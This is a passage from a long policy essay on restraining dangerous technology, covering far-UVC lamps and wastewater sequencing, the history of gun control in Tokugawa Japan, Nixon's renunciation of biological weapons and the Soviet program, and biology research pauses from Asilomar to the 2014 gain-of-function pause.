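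Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, less than seven months after Glasswing began. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, so Glasswing's partners probably still have better tools than most attackers. But their lead over people who can download a strong model looks more like months than the half decade von Neumann expected from secrecy. A company can use a few months to fix the software it runs itself, but hospitals and power companies with old equipment may need far longer.

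### Light and sewage

Some defenses largely avoid the problem of separation, because an attacker learns very little from knowing how they work. One example is far-ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers. Ordinary germicidal lamps use longer wavelengths that can injure skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-ultraviolet light also damages airborne viruses and bacteria, but the outermost layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it before it reaches living cells.

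In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room and measured how many stayed alive in the air. Running five lamps reduced that number by about 98 percent. This was equivalent to replacing the room's air an additional 184 times an hour, far more than an ordinary ventilation system could provide.

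Lamps that are already installed would also begin to work against a new virus on the first day, before anyone had identified it, whereas a vaccine designer has to know which virus to target. Sandbrink et al. would class the lamps as a defensive technology, and a funder can recognize them as such without settling whether biology as a whole is dangerous. They would do nothing against a disease that spreads mainly by touch or through food.

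A laboratory chamber is much simpler than a school or an office, and people who use those buildings also catch diseases in many other places. The light also produces small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with other chemicals in the air, so good ventilation still matters. As of 2026, companies sell the lamps, but few buildings have them, and researchers have little direct evidence of how many infections they prevent in everyday use.

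Sequencing wastewater could reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor. Infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Most monitoring programs test only for diseases on a list, so they would miss an unfamiliar virus. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for suspicious patterns, such as an unknown sequence that becomes more common every week. Such monitoring offers little to an attacker, apart from some idea of how large an outbreak has to be before anyone detects it.

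Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller. The United States has had a national wastewater monitoring system since 2020, which mainly tests for particular diseases. Broad sequencing is much less common in 2026, partly because it costs more and because a new virus may make up a tiny share of the genetic material in a sample. Health officials must also be willing to act on an ambiguous signal before hospitals fill up.

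Both technologies already work well enough to use, so speeding up their adoption mainly requires funding. The owner of an office building pays for its lamps, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the workers would otherwise have infected. Governments could order lamps and sequencing in advance, as Warp Speed did with vaccines, so that manufacturers and laboratories expand before the next pandemic.

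## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

People who think a society can give up a powerful technology often cite Japan, which is said to have mastered the gun in the sixteenth century and then gone back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Most historians of Japan reject this story. It comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin hoped the book would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons, and a text published by the Nippon Foundation quotes him as calling Japan's experiment "a model for the whole world". A 2003 course sheet from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise says that Japan turned back progress on the gun, and includes the question of whether Western culture could do the same with a destructive technology.

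### The arrival and spread of guns

In 1543, a ship carrying Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from MLIT, the Japanese ministry that oversees tourism, the island's lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. A matchlock fires when a smoldering cord touches the powder. Simple handguns from mainland Asia had reached Japan earlier, but few armies used them. The new guns spread quickly, and workshops in several places were making them within two years.

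Regional lords had been fighting each other for decades, so they had good reason to want a weapon that a farmer could learn to use in days. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, Watt (1979) repeats Perrin's figure of 10,000 gunners in one army at a battle in 1575. Later historians think the army had far fewer, but guns were clearly common by the end of the century. In 1600, for example, the lord of Sendai fielded 1,200 gunners alongside 850 spearmen, 420 horsemen and 200 archers. Perrin believed Japan probably had more guns, better guns and better gunners than any European country, and was behind only in artillery.

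### The Tokugawa restrictions

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil wars in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family governed Japan until 1867. In 1607, Ieyasu's government ordered gunsmiths to work in the town of Nagahama and to clear every order with officials in Edo (now Tokyo). It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, to give them less reason to sell in secret. The port of Sakai, where the shogun's influence was still weak, kept its own gunsmiths.

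The government also restricted ownership. From 1657, villagers in the region around Edo could generally keep guns only for hunting or protecting crops from animals, and officials soon began issuing licenses. In the 1680s, the government extended similar rules to the rest of the country.

Sakai's gunsmiths still made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after Ieyasu became shogun, but by 1700 they made no more than about 500 a year. Some lords evaded the controls. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking, then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*.

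### Perrin's account

Perrin claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for over two hundred years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Kirkus Reviews (1979) stresses that, in his account, this happened gradually and the government never formally banned guns.

Some of Perrin's evidence came from government orders. Lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* reports that by 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate, equipping 10,000 gunners would have taken about fifty years. Other accounts give the same figures as totals for nearly half a century, which would make production at Nagahama even smaller. Perrin also wrote that the shogun showed no interest in a Dutch gift of flintlock pistols, which need no burning cord. In 1855 an American naval officer, John Rodgers, visited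 Tanegashima and wrote that its people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms".

Perrin's main explanation was that the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, resented guns. They had spent their careers mastering the sword, the spear and the bow, and a peasant with brief training could now kill them with a gun. He also thought that the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, that foreigners considered Japan too strong to invade, and that many Japanese associated guns with a Western culture they despised. According to the Nippon Foundation's text, it is implausible that ethics or taste alone would settle a question on which a country's survival depends.

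In an afterword, Perrin concluded that people can control technology. Watt doubted that so general a conclusion could be drawn from a feudal country that was closed to outsiders and had long been at peace.

### What the historians found

Reviewing the book, the historian Conrad Totman offered a simpler explanation, which lupusyonderboy quotes: "Guns went out of style because war ended." Once the samurai had stopped fighting each other and the public posed little threat, guns were an expensive and awkward way to keep order.

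Other historians dispute that guns disappeared at all. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, an article that shares its main title with Perrin's book, collects their evidence from local records:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Parts of the Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | more than 1,000 |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
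| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 |

In Matsumoto, the warriors had only 200 guns, so the villagers were better armed than the class that supposedly monopolized force. Modern estimates put the number of guns in circulation nationwide at 150,000 to 200,000, most of them probably old.

A rebellion that began in southern Japan in 1637 also makes Perrin's starting date look odd. After troops crushed it, one local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area. The government soon removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

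Villagers needed guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, which sometimes attacked people too. David Howell, a historian who studied villages around Edo, found that for much of the period people thought of a gun as a farm tool. Warriors also kept their guns. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012) describes how lords and shoguns paraded them at weddings, funerals and hunts, while gunmaking continued and new weapons went into the shogun's arsenals. Marksmanship became a respectable martial art with its own schools.

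Villagers and lords rarely shot each other, even though both had guns. Enomoto attributes this partly to fear. A 1610 ordinance threatened to destroy any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who took guns to protests fired them as signals. The villages policed gun ownership themselves, and one village took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone it trusted.

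This restraint in using guns is arguably more impressive than the disappearance of guns that Perrin described, because people still had access to them. It has little to do with Japan's strict gun laws today, which Enomoto traces to the Allied occupation after 1945. American commanders ordered the Japanese government to disarm the population, despite the government's objections.

### What survives of the claim

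Japan kept its guns, but peace alone does not explain their decline. The government began to control gunmaking in 1607, eight years before Ieyasu defeated his last major rivals at Osaka. The secret works at Sendai suggest that at least one lord wanted more guns than the shogun would allow. Alexander Astroth, also quoted by lupusyonderboy, argues that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. Lauro attributes the decline to a combination of peace, the restrictions and limited contact with foreigners.

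The mixed explanation seems the most likely, partly because the causes are hard to separate. Lords who could not buy guns were less able to start a war, and without a war they had less reason to buy guns. Perrin's claim holds up only in part. A government did limit the production of a major weapon and let its development nearly stop for about two centuries, but in the terms used for modern proposals, this is closer to very strict pacing than to relinquishment. The shogunate mainly wanted to stop other lords from overthrowing it, a less inspiring motive than Perrin's readers might hope for.

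### Why restraint was cheap

The shogunate had unusual power over anyone who might have broken its rules. It required each lord to spend alternate years in Edo and to leave his wife and heir there as hostages. Guards on the roads checked travelers for guns going into the city and for hostages escaping from it. A lord who obeyed could therefore be fairly confident that his neighbors were obeying too. In Grace's game about building a dangerous technology, mutual restraint is stable when both players have this kind of confidence in each other.

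Peace made the controls on firearms easy to obey. A lord with few guns lost little if nobody attacked him, and a matchlock was of little use for personal defense because its owner had to light the cord first. The controls hurt the gunsmiths, many of whom went into debt or took up other work, but there were few of them, and the government paid some to stay idle.

The shogunate also limited foreign contact, expelling the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confining the Dutch to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. No foreign army tried to invade for the next two centuries, so improvements in European weapons did not immediately affect Japan's safety.

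Modern technologies rarely meet all these conditions. A national government has the central power to restrain its own laboratories, but it also has foreign rivals who could exploit that restraint. lupusyonderboy compares disarming Japan's warring houses to disarming the Earth's warring powers. The Earth is isolated, as Japan was, so a worldwide agreement would leave no outside rivals, but no world government exists to enforce it. Isolation is not always necessary, though, as the renunciation of biological weapons shows.

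Japan's small number of gunsmiths also made firearms easier to restrict. The most advanced AI chips likewise come from only a few companies, and bomb-grade nuclear material from only a few facilities, but engineered viruses could come from many laboratories. Peace meant that Japan gave up little by restricting guns, but restraint would require giving up more today, even in peacetime, because AI and biotechnology are valuable to people who have no interest in fighting.

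### What it cost

Isolation postpones some of the disadvantages of halting weapons development. If a foreign rival's weapons improve by 1 percent a year while a country's own stay the same, the rival's will be about 10 percent better after ten years but more than seven times better after two hundred. A short halt is therefore less risky than a long one for a country that cannot be sure of remaining isolated.

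Japan had some warning that its isolation was ending. In 1808, a British warship entered Nagasaki harbor. In 1841, Takashima Shūhan, a samurai from Nagasaki who had imported Dutch guns, demonstrated Western methods of warfare for the shogunate. The following year, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged the coastal defenses around Edo to be poor, and Britain defeated China in the First Opium War.

Even so, Japan was badly outmatched when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steam-powered. His ships carried heavy guns that could fire explosive shells. The Japanese coastal batteries had few cannon as powerful, and Japan had no navy that could match the Americans at sea. Perry returned with a larger squadron in 1854 and obtained a treaty that opened two ports to American ships.

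The shogunate hurried to build batteries on artificial islands in Edo Bay, and the southern domain of Saga was already casting iron cannon using a Dutch manual. But the shogunate was short of money and could not strengthen the country without letting the lords rearm too. In 1864, a squadron from four Western countries still destroyed the Chōshū domain's coastal batteries at Shimonoseki.

Rifles were easier to acquire than a navy. The shogunate ordered 30,000 modern Prussian-designed rifles in 1866 and 40,000 rifles from France in 1867, though only some of the French rifles had arrived by the end of that year. Chōshū and other domains also armed themselves, and in 1868 their forces defeated the shogun's. The controls had protected the Tokugawa from the other lords for two and a half centuries, and abandoning them helped end the family's rule. By 1880, the new national army had a rifle designed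 and made in Japan.

Gun control caused only part of Japan's weakness in 1853. It had left the country with a small gunmaking industry that depended on official permission and had little reason to improve its guns. But by Perrin's own account, Japanese artillery was already inferior to Europe's in the sixteenth century, before the controls began, and a larger stock of muskets would not have stopped a steam warship.

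Seclusion probably did more harm at sea. The government had restricted the building of oceangoing ships since the early seventeenth century, and most news of European technology came through the few Dutch traders at Nagasaki. Japan also lacked the industrial growth that had given Britain and the United States steam engines and cheap iron. China never gave up firearms and traded more with Europeans than Japan did, yet Britain defeated it easily. Japan probably could not have resisted Perry even if the Tokugawa had never restricted guns. The gun controls better explain Japan's outdated infantry weapons, which it replaced within about fifteen years, mostly by buying from countries that had continued to develop theirs.

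## The renunciation of biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Tokugawa shoguns, by contrast, had restricted guns in a country they ruled and no foreign army was trying to invade. The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969, the Army ran a research center at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant in Arkansas, and it held stocks of several agents, including anthrax.

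### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons and "all other methods of biological warfare", and confined American research to defensive measures such as immunization, in his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks, which the Army destroyed between 1971 and 1973. In his spoken *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he added that the defensive research might also lead to better immunization against ordinary diseases.

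The public heard only part of the decision. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent senior officials the full version in a top-secret memo, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The memo contained the same limit to defensive work but still allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that officials needed to understand to plan defenses. This exception makes practical sense because someone who designs a gas mask has to know how small an enemy could make the particles. But it also left the government to judge for itself how much offensive research its defenses required. Officials had already asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research at a meeting in October 1969, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons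 Convention*.

Nixon kept chemical weapons. His memorandum retired the phrase "Chemical and Biological Warfare", which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird disliked because it lumped together two separate programs. Separating them made it easier to end the biological program while keeping the chemical one.

Nixon's announcement also left unresolved the status of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins don't multiply or spread from person to person, and chemists can make some of them without any organism. The New York Times reported that officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological. The White House ordered a review in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, and in February 1970 Nixon gave up toxin weapons too. That decision, summarized in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United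 States Policy on Toxins*, again allowed research for defense.

| Category | What the United States gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | All use, and all weapons and stocks | Research for defense, including the offensive aspects that defense required |
| Toxins, from February 1970 | Offensive production, stockpiling and use | Research for defense |
| Lethal and incapacitating chemicals | Using them first | Stocks for deterrence and retaliation |
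| Tear gas and herbicides | Nothing | Use in war, under separate rules |

After the renunciation, the CIA should have destroyed its poisons, but it kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. In 1975, the Church Committee, a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, questioned former CIA officials about the poisons. One testified that he had understood a CIA technical unit might have a small amount.

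### Why the United States could do without them

Laird had asked for a review of the chemical and biological programs in the spring of 1969, when they were already unpopular. A year earlier, thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) notes that Congress's own restrictions on transporting and testing such agents became law six days before Nixon's announcement.

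The review found that biological weapons had doubtful military value. Most agents take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and their effects depend on wind and sunlight. A contagious agent might also infect the attacker's own troops or allies. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to the speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep some offensive capability.

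Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, emphasized the danger that the weapons would spread. Biological weapons were potentially cheap, and American research was showing other countries how to make them. In secret trials in the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft had sprayed agents upwind of barges carrying monkeys. The results suggested that a single plane could infect people over a very large area.

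The United States could consider biological weapons nearly useless to itself and still have reason to fear that other countries would get them. A country without nuclear weapons would gain a great deal from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, while a superpower would gain little and would lose part of its advantage over everyone else. Nixon could therefore see, without trusting the Soviet Union, that renunciation served the American national interest.

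In Grace's game, a player who abstains while the other builds loses heavily. But if the review was right, the United States would lose almost nothing by abstaining, whatever the Soviet Union did, and few rivals in a technological race are in that position.

### A treaty that bans a purpose

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969, and Nixon supported its aims. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It had 184 member countries by its 2022 review conference, according to CBW Events, which publishes the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on the treaty's meetings.

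Under Article I of the convention, members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The convention doesn't list forbidden organisms, so a laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine. A country with tons of it is in violation, because no vaccine program needs that much.

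This approach partly avoids von Neumann's objection that nobody can divide a field into useful and harmful subjects. The drafters banned a use of biology without banning any subject within it. The rule also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, whereas a list of banned organisms would have missed those that genetic engineers have made since.

The disadvantage is that inspectors can't tell a facility's purpose by looking at it. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. Quantities are a better clue, but a country can keep them small until it wants a weapon. If a strain of bacteria doubles every hour, one gram can become a ton in twenty hours, given enough equipment and nutrients. Destroying a biological stockpile is therefore much weaker evidence of disarmament than destroying a stock of plutonium, which takes years to replace.

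The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that took formal custody of the convention, along with the United States and Britain, but it was also expanding its own biological weapons program. In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed drugs and vaccines for civilians. Some of its institutes did make vaccines, but others worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

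Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. He later estimated that the whole Soviet program employed more than 60,000 people at its peak, about half of them in Biopreparat. He also said that a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year in wartime. His account depends partly on memory, and historians doubt some of its details, but American teams who later visited Stepnogorsk found a plant built on that scale.

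The clearest sign of the program had come in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. It killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible. In 1992, Meselson led a team to the city. The researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometers away. The pattern fit a release of spores into the air on a single day, and the team estimated that the amount could have been less than a gram.

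Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, was by then the president of Russia. In 1992, he admitted that military work had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered an end to offensive work. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's laboratories. But Russia never opened its main military sites, the visits stopped within a few years, and American officials have continued to accuse Russia of having an offensive program.

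### Whether restraint cost the United States anything

Nixon had promised that his decision would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", because intelligence agencies would watch what others did. He was wrong about this. The agencies suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk, but they missed most of the Soviet program for fifteen years and grasped its size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

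The surprise did not lead to an attack, however, and an American arsenal probably would not have prevented the Soviet buildup. The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in the 1920s and continued throughout the years when the United States had its own program. Several former Soviet scientists said that they or their superiors had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass on false reports of a secret program, which would have undermined the example the United States had set by renouncing the weapons.

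The Soviet experience shows that one country's restraint does little to convince a suspicious rival, especially if nobody can check it. Nixon hoped other countries would follow his example, and many signed the treaty, but the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most to American security, expanded its weapons program. The policy was still tolerable because its success did not depend on Soviet good faith.

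Renunciation also had a benefit that did not depend on what rivals did. After 1969 the United States no longer risked an accident at a weapons plant like the one at Sverdlovsk, which killed Soviet citizens. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center.

The effect on defensive knowledge is harder to judge. American scientists lost experience in producing and spreading agents on a large scale, so they knew less about what an enemy could do. But they could still study vaccines and protective equipment, and even offensive methods where defense required it.

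The United States was nevertheless poorly defended against biological weapons by the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The United States sent about half a million troops to the region but vaccinated only about 150,000 against anthrax and 8,000 against botulinum toxin, because supplies were short. American regulators had licensed the anthrax vaccine in 1970, but the government had not bought enough doses, even though Nixon's policy did not prevent it from buying more.

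### Defensive work that looks offensive

In September 2001, three reporters at *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects that tested the limits of the exception for defensive research. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, to learn how well it worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. The factory produced harmless bacteria that behave somewhat like anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had reported, to find out whether the American vaccine protected against it.

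Each project had a plausible defensive reason. For example, it is dangerous to rely on a vaccine that fails against a known enemy strain, and the United States had tried and failed to get a sample of the strain from Russia. But an outsider who discovered the same three projects in another country might well conclude that the country was preparing for biological war, because the projects covered an agent, a factory and a bomb.

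The bomblet was the hardest to defend legally. Article I allows members to keep agents for protective purposes, but its paragraph on weapons and delivery equipment has no such exception. Critics therefore argued that a country may not build a germ bomb for any reason. The government's defenders replied that the model lacked a fuse and other essential parts, and that nobody had designed it for hostile use. The second reply is risky, since any government can say the same about its prototypes.

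Secrecy made the dispute worse. Members of the convention have agreed to exchange annual declarations about their defensive programs, and the United States had left these projects out. Publishing a test of a vaccine's weaknesses could help an attacker, but a government could disclose that such a project exists, and who oversees it, without releasing the results.

Defensive research can also be dangerous in itself. In the weeks after the newspaper's report, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, and five people died. In December 2001, the National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents, reported that the spores might have come from the American program. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, had sent them. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific panel found in 2011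 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins got the material and skill for the attacks from his work in a defensive program.

### Verification talks up to 2026

In the 1990s, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch determined cheats but could expose defensive secrets and trade secrets. The talks collapsed. Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when members created a working group to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures", as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records.

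Verification has since gained unexpected support. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that he wanted an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and China called for a binding protocol two months later. In *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), Guthrie asks whether countries would trust an AI system if nobody could explain its conclusions, or if its training required secret information. An AI system might help detect suspicious patterns in trade or research, but it would still have to infer what equipment was being used for when the same equipment has several uses.

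The group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement or waste time. During the December 2025 session, CBW Events reported that one delegation's behavior was consistent with either great care over the text or a deliberate attempt to use up the time.

By the end of the session the following August, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). That figure overstates their progress, because none of the agreed passages binds anyone until the whole report is adopted, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Members also disagreed about export controls, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Some want easier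 access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons program.

The working group's last session is scheduled for December 7 to 11, 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The draft would create another working group to discuss what verification arrangements are possible, so agreeing on it would not bring inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members will consider the results at a review conference in 2027, more than half a century after they banned the weapons.

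### Relinquishment joined to defense

The American decision was a selective relinquishment. Nixon gave up biological weapons, kept the research that might protect people from them, and left the rest of biology alone. Biologists developed genetic engineering and many new vaccines in the following decades. The case offers almost no support for a broad slowdown, since nobody slowed the field and the people who wanted to get rid of the weapons did not think they needed to slow it.

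The renunciation of biological weapons better supports the idea of treating dangerous and defensive work differently. Guthrie thinks the convention played a major part in keeping these weapons from becoming widespread. How much it contributed is uncertain, because the military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon would have discouraged other governments too. Still, a government that wants biological weapons now has to hide them, which limits whom it can hire and what it can test. The Soviet Union hid an enormous program, but it was a closed society with great resources, and few other countries could have done the same.

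The evidence for speeding up defenses is weaker. Nixon permitted defensive research, but it had neither the funding nor the urgency of Operation Warp Speed. Two decades later, American troops depended on scarce doses of a vaccine from 1970.

Giving up biological weapons also required unusually little sacrifice. No company earned money from them, no patient needed them, and the government that gave them up had a more powerful weapon in reserve. Scientists who pause civilian research, by contrast, give up work that they and their funders want.

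## Research pauses in biology since 1974

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on experiments that several laboratories were already planning. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so the biologists feared that bacteria with new genes might spread from a laboratory and cause disease.

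Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. They urged caution about copying other animal DNA and left the rest of the field alone. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the risk, and that the halt would postpone or end some worthwhile research. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg recalled that the group had realized not every experiment was dangerous.

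### From a halt to graded containment

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 from the news media, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should happen next. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that an overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume under suitable precautions.

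*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The lowest required ordinary good habits, such as not eating in the laboratory, and the highest required air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. A few experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976.

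The guidelines also required some experiments to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Participants at Asilomar had begun planning safer bacteria in unscheduled workshops during the conference. They used the pause to start work on a safety technology, as supporters of a moratorium hope people will.

The moratorium itself probably held back few defenses, because nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA. American regulators approved the first drug made with it, human insulin, in 1982, and the first vaccine, against hepatitis B, in 1986. Even if the moratorium delayed both by its full seven months, that delay was short compared with the years of development that followed.

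The containment rules lasted longer and caused more trouble. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a secure enough laboratory. The experiment failed because of contamination. A rival team at the company Genentech succeeded that year using synthetic DNA, which was subject to looser rules.

Within a few years, most scientists had concluded from experience that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the guidelines. The moratorium therefore probably prevented little or no disease. It may still have been a sensible precaution, since nobody knew in 1974 that the dangers were minimal and little was lost by waiting. The National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' caution with calming public fears and helping the research proceed smoothly. That is plausible, but the publicity also alarmed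 some people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the work at Harvard for several months before passing its own rules in 1977.

### The gain-of-function pause

Halting research on dangerous viruses was more likely to affect defenses, because many of the researchers were trying to develop vaccines and drugs. In 2011, two teams doing gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, alarmed other scientists by making forms of H5N1 bird flu that might spread more easily among mammals. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories raised new doubts about safety.

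On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause did not cover computer modeling, or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The government expected to spend 12 months weighing the risks and benefits, but the pause lasted 38 months.

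Mice are mammals, so the pause also stopped researchers from adapting the MERS virus to make mice sicker. They wanted such a virus because they had no small laboratory animal in which to test drugs and vaccines against MERS, which was then spreading in the Middle East. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, questioned whether it was wise to halt that work during an outbreak, according to KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Another researcher, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, said her stop-work order even covered monitoring of the flu viruses already in circulation. The government answered the following month that the pause was not meant to stop such monitoring.

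The mouse research resumed within two months. At a meeting in December 2014, coronavirus researchers argued that their changes to the virus would make it worse for mice but probably not for people. This persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, that it was "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium on coronavirus work, as KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports. The next day, NIH told some of the researchers that they could continue.

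NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and the final count was 21. Officials eventually exempted ten of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that all ten concerned flu or MERS. By the time the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins thought the other 11 were probably obsolete.

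### What the pause cost

The clearest loss was about two months of work on mouse models for MERS. A longer delay might have mattered a lot. In 2020, scientists from NIH, Moderna and several universities reported that an mRNA vaccine against MERS had protected mice from a mouse-adapted form of the virus. This supported the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses the same method to stabilize the surface protein. Researchers had been able to publish that method for MERS in 2017, during the pause, because the pause did not cover work on isolated proteins.

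Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu teams, warned in 2014 that repeated pauses would slow improvements in flu vaccines and antiviral drugs. Supporters of his research argue that nature may produce a dangerous strain anyway, so it is better to learn in advance which mutations to watch for. If health officials found those mutations in birds, they could start preparing a vaccine before the virus spread among people.

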